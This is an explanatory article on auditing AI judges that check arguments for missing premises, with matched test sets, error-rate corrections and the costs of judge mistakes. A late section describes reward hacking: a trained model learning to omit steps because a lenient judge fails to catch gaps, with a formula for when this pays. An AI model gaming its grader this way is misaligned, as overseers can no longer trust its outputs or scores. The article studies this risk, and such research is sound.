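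More thorough procedures did better. One prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With a large reasoning budget, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others, but it was nearly useless when the judge had little room for reasoning. A judge assessing an argument could similarly list what the conclusion depends on before deciding whether the author supplied it.

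### Auditing a judge before relying on it

Published detection rates come from particular models, prompts and kinds of text, so anyone who plans to rely on a judge should test it on their own material. The basic tool is a set of matched arguments that differ only in the flaw. For example:

| Version | Argument | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | The bridge may open if its latest inspection found no faults. That inspection was in May and found none. So the bridge may open. | Pass |
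| Missing premise | The bridge may open if its latest inspection found no faults. That inspection was in May. So the bridge may open. | Flag |
| Contradiction | The bridge may open if its latest inspection found no faults. That inspection was in May and found several. So the bridge may open. | Flag |
| Harmless change | If inspectors found nothing wrong last time, the bridge may open. They last inspected it in May and found nothing wrong. So the bridge may open. | Pass |

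The harmless change shows whether the judge reacts to any edit. A judge that flags the second version but passes the first and last has probably responded to the missing premise. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges similarly, subtracting their false alarms on matched cases from the flaws they catch.

Each kind of flaw needs its own score, because judges that catch nearly all circular reasoning may overlook most missing steps. An average across all kinds would mainly reflect how many items of each kind the tester included. Several versions of one argument provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated arguments, so the margins of error should allow for that.

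The test needs many sound arguments. A judge that raises no false alarms on 40 of them could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 7%. If one item in a hundred is flawed, a 7% rate would make nearly nine in ten flags wrong, even if the judge caught every flaw.

An expert should then read the judge's reasons, because the judge will flag some flawed arguments for the wrong reason, and some apparent false alarms will be correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided a planted error. None was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, two came from labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. The expert should also read some of the arguments the judge passed, looking for claims the judge has attributed to the author.

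Anyone who adjusts the prompt or the cutoff should set aside some items for the final test. A cutoff that works on planted flaws may also fail on real texts. In a test by Fox and colleagues, a judge gave a perfect 10 to at least 90% of the clean notes, so any lower score could serve as a flag. When the same judge scored real notes from commercial products, it gave a 10 to only 55.8% of those in which a panel had found nothing wrong.

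An audit can go out of date quickly. A supplier's upgrade to the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge lowered the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses hadn't become worse. Running a small fixed set of matched arguments every week would catch a change like that.

### What a mistake costs

When a judge is used for sorting, a person reads whatever it flags, so a wrong flag wastes some reading time. In the earlier example, o4-mini would flag 458 of the 1,000 solutions for reading and miss only six of the 100 flawed ones. Many teams would accept that, but they might not if the six errors could end up in a bridge design.

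When the judge's comments go back to the writer, correct comments matter more than complete ones. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The revised answers met 70% of the requirements, down from 84%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%. Confident but mistaken criticism may also lead a student to make a good argument worse.

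In benchmark scores, random mistakes partly cancel out over many items, but leniency doesn't. If an audit has measured the judge's error rates, a simple formula can correct for them:

true share flawed = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ net discrimination

In the o4-mini example, the judge flags 45.8% of the solutions. Subtracting 40.4 and dividing by 53.8 gives the true figure of 10%. Zhang and colleagues note that the formula doesn't help when a check flags nothing, as theirs did, because there is no signal to correct. It can also mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, for example if the judge is more lenient towards its own company's models.

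Training rewards are riskier, because the model being trained adapts to the judge's mistakes. If the judge fills in missing steps, a solution with a gap earns as much as a complete one, so training doesn't reward including the step and may even reward leaving it out. Suppose a model gets a difficult step wrong 20% of the time and the judge catches 90% of wrong steps. Writing the step out then loses marks 18% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B flagged only 13.7% of the solutions with a missing step, so with a judge like that, the model would lose marks less often by omitting the step. GPT-oss-20B flagged 41.1%, so with that judge it would be better to write the step out.

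More generally, leaving a gap pays if

detection rate for missing steps < chance of getting the step wrong × detection rate for wrong steps

This leaves out false alarms and any reward for brevity, which would make gaps more attractive. It also suggests that making a judge better at catching wrong steps could encourage gaps, unless the judge also gets better at catching gaps.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* identifies a likely major challenge, reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of improving its work. But the study didn't train a model against the judge. Liao and colleagues also left the effect of inconsistent judges on training for later work. Sun and colleagues explain why process reward models accept gaps, but their explanation concerns how those models learn to judge, not what they teach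 other models to write. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model with judges that differ only in how well they detect missing steps, then have experts count the gaps in each copy's solutions.

When a judge makes a final decision, such as an exam mark or the rejection of a paper, nobody is left to catch its mistakes. Whether using a judge is acceptable then depends partly on the alternative. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1's marks for the pupils' essays were slightly closer to the experts' marks than those of three administrative assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues recommend using judges to replace or supplement graders without expertise. But when the decision depends on one missing premise, unlike an essay's overall mark, someone should read the argument itself even if the judge doesn't flag it, because the judge may have silently supplied the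 premise.
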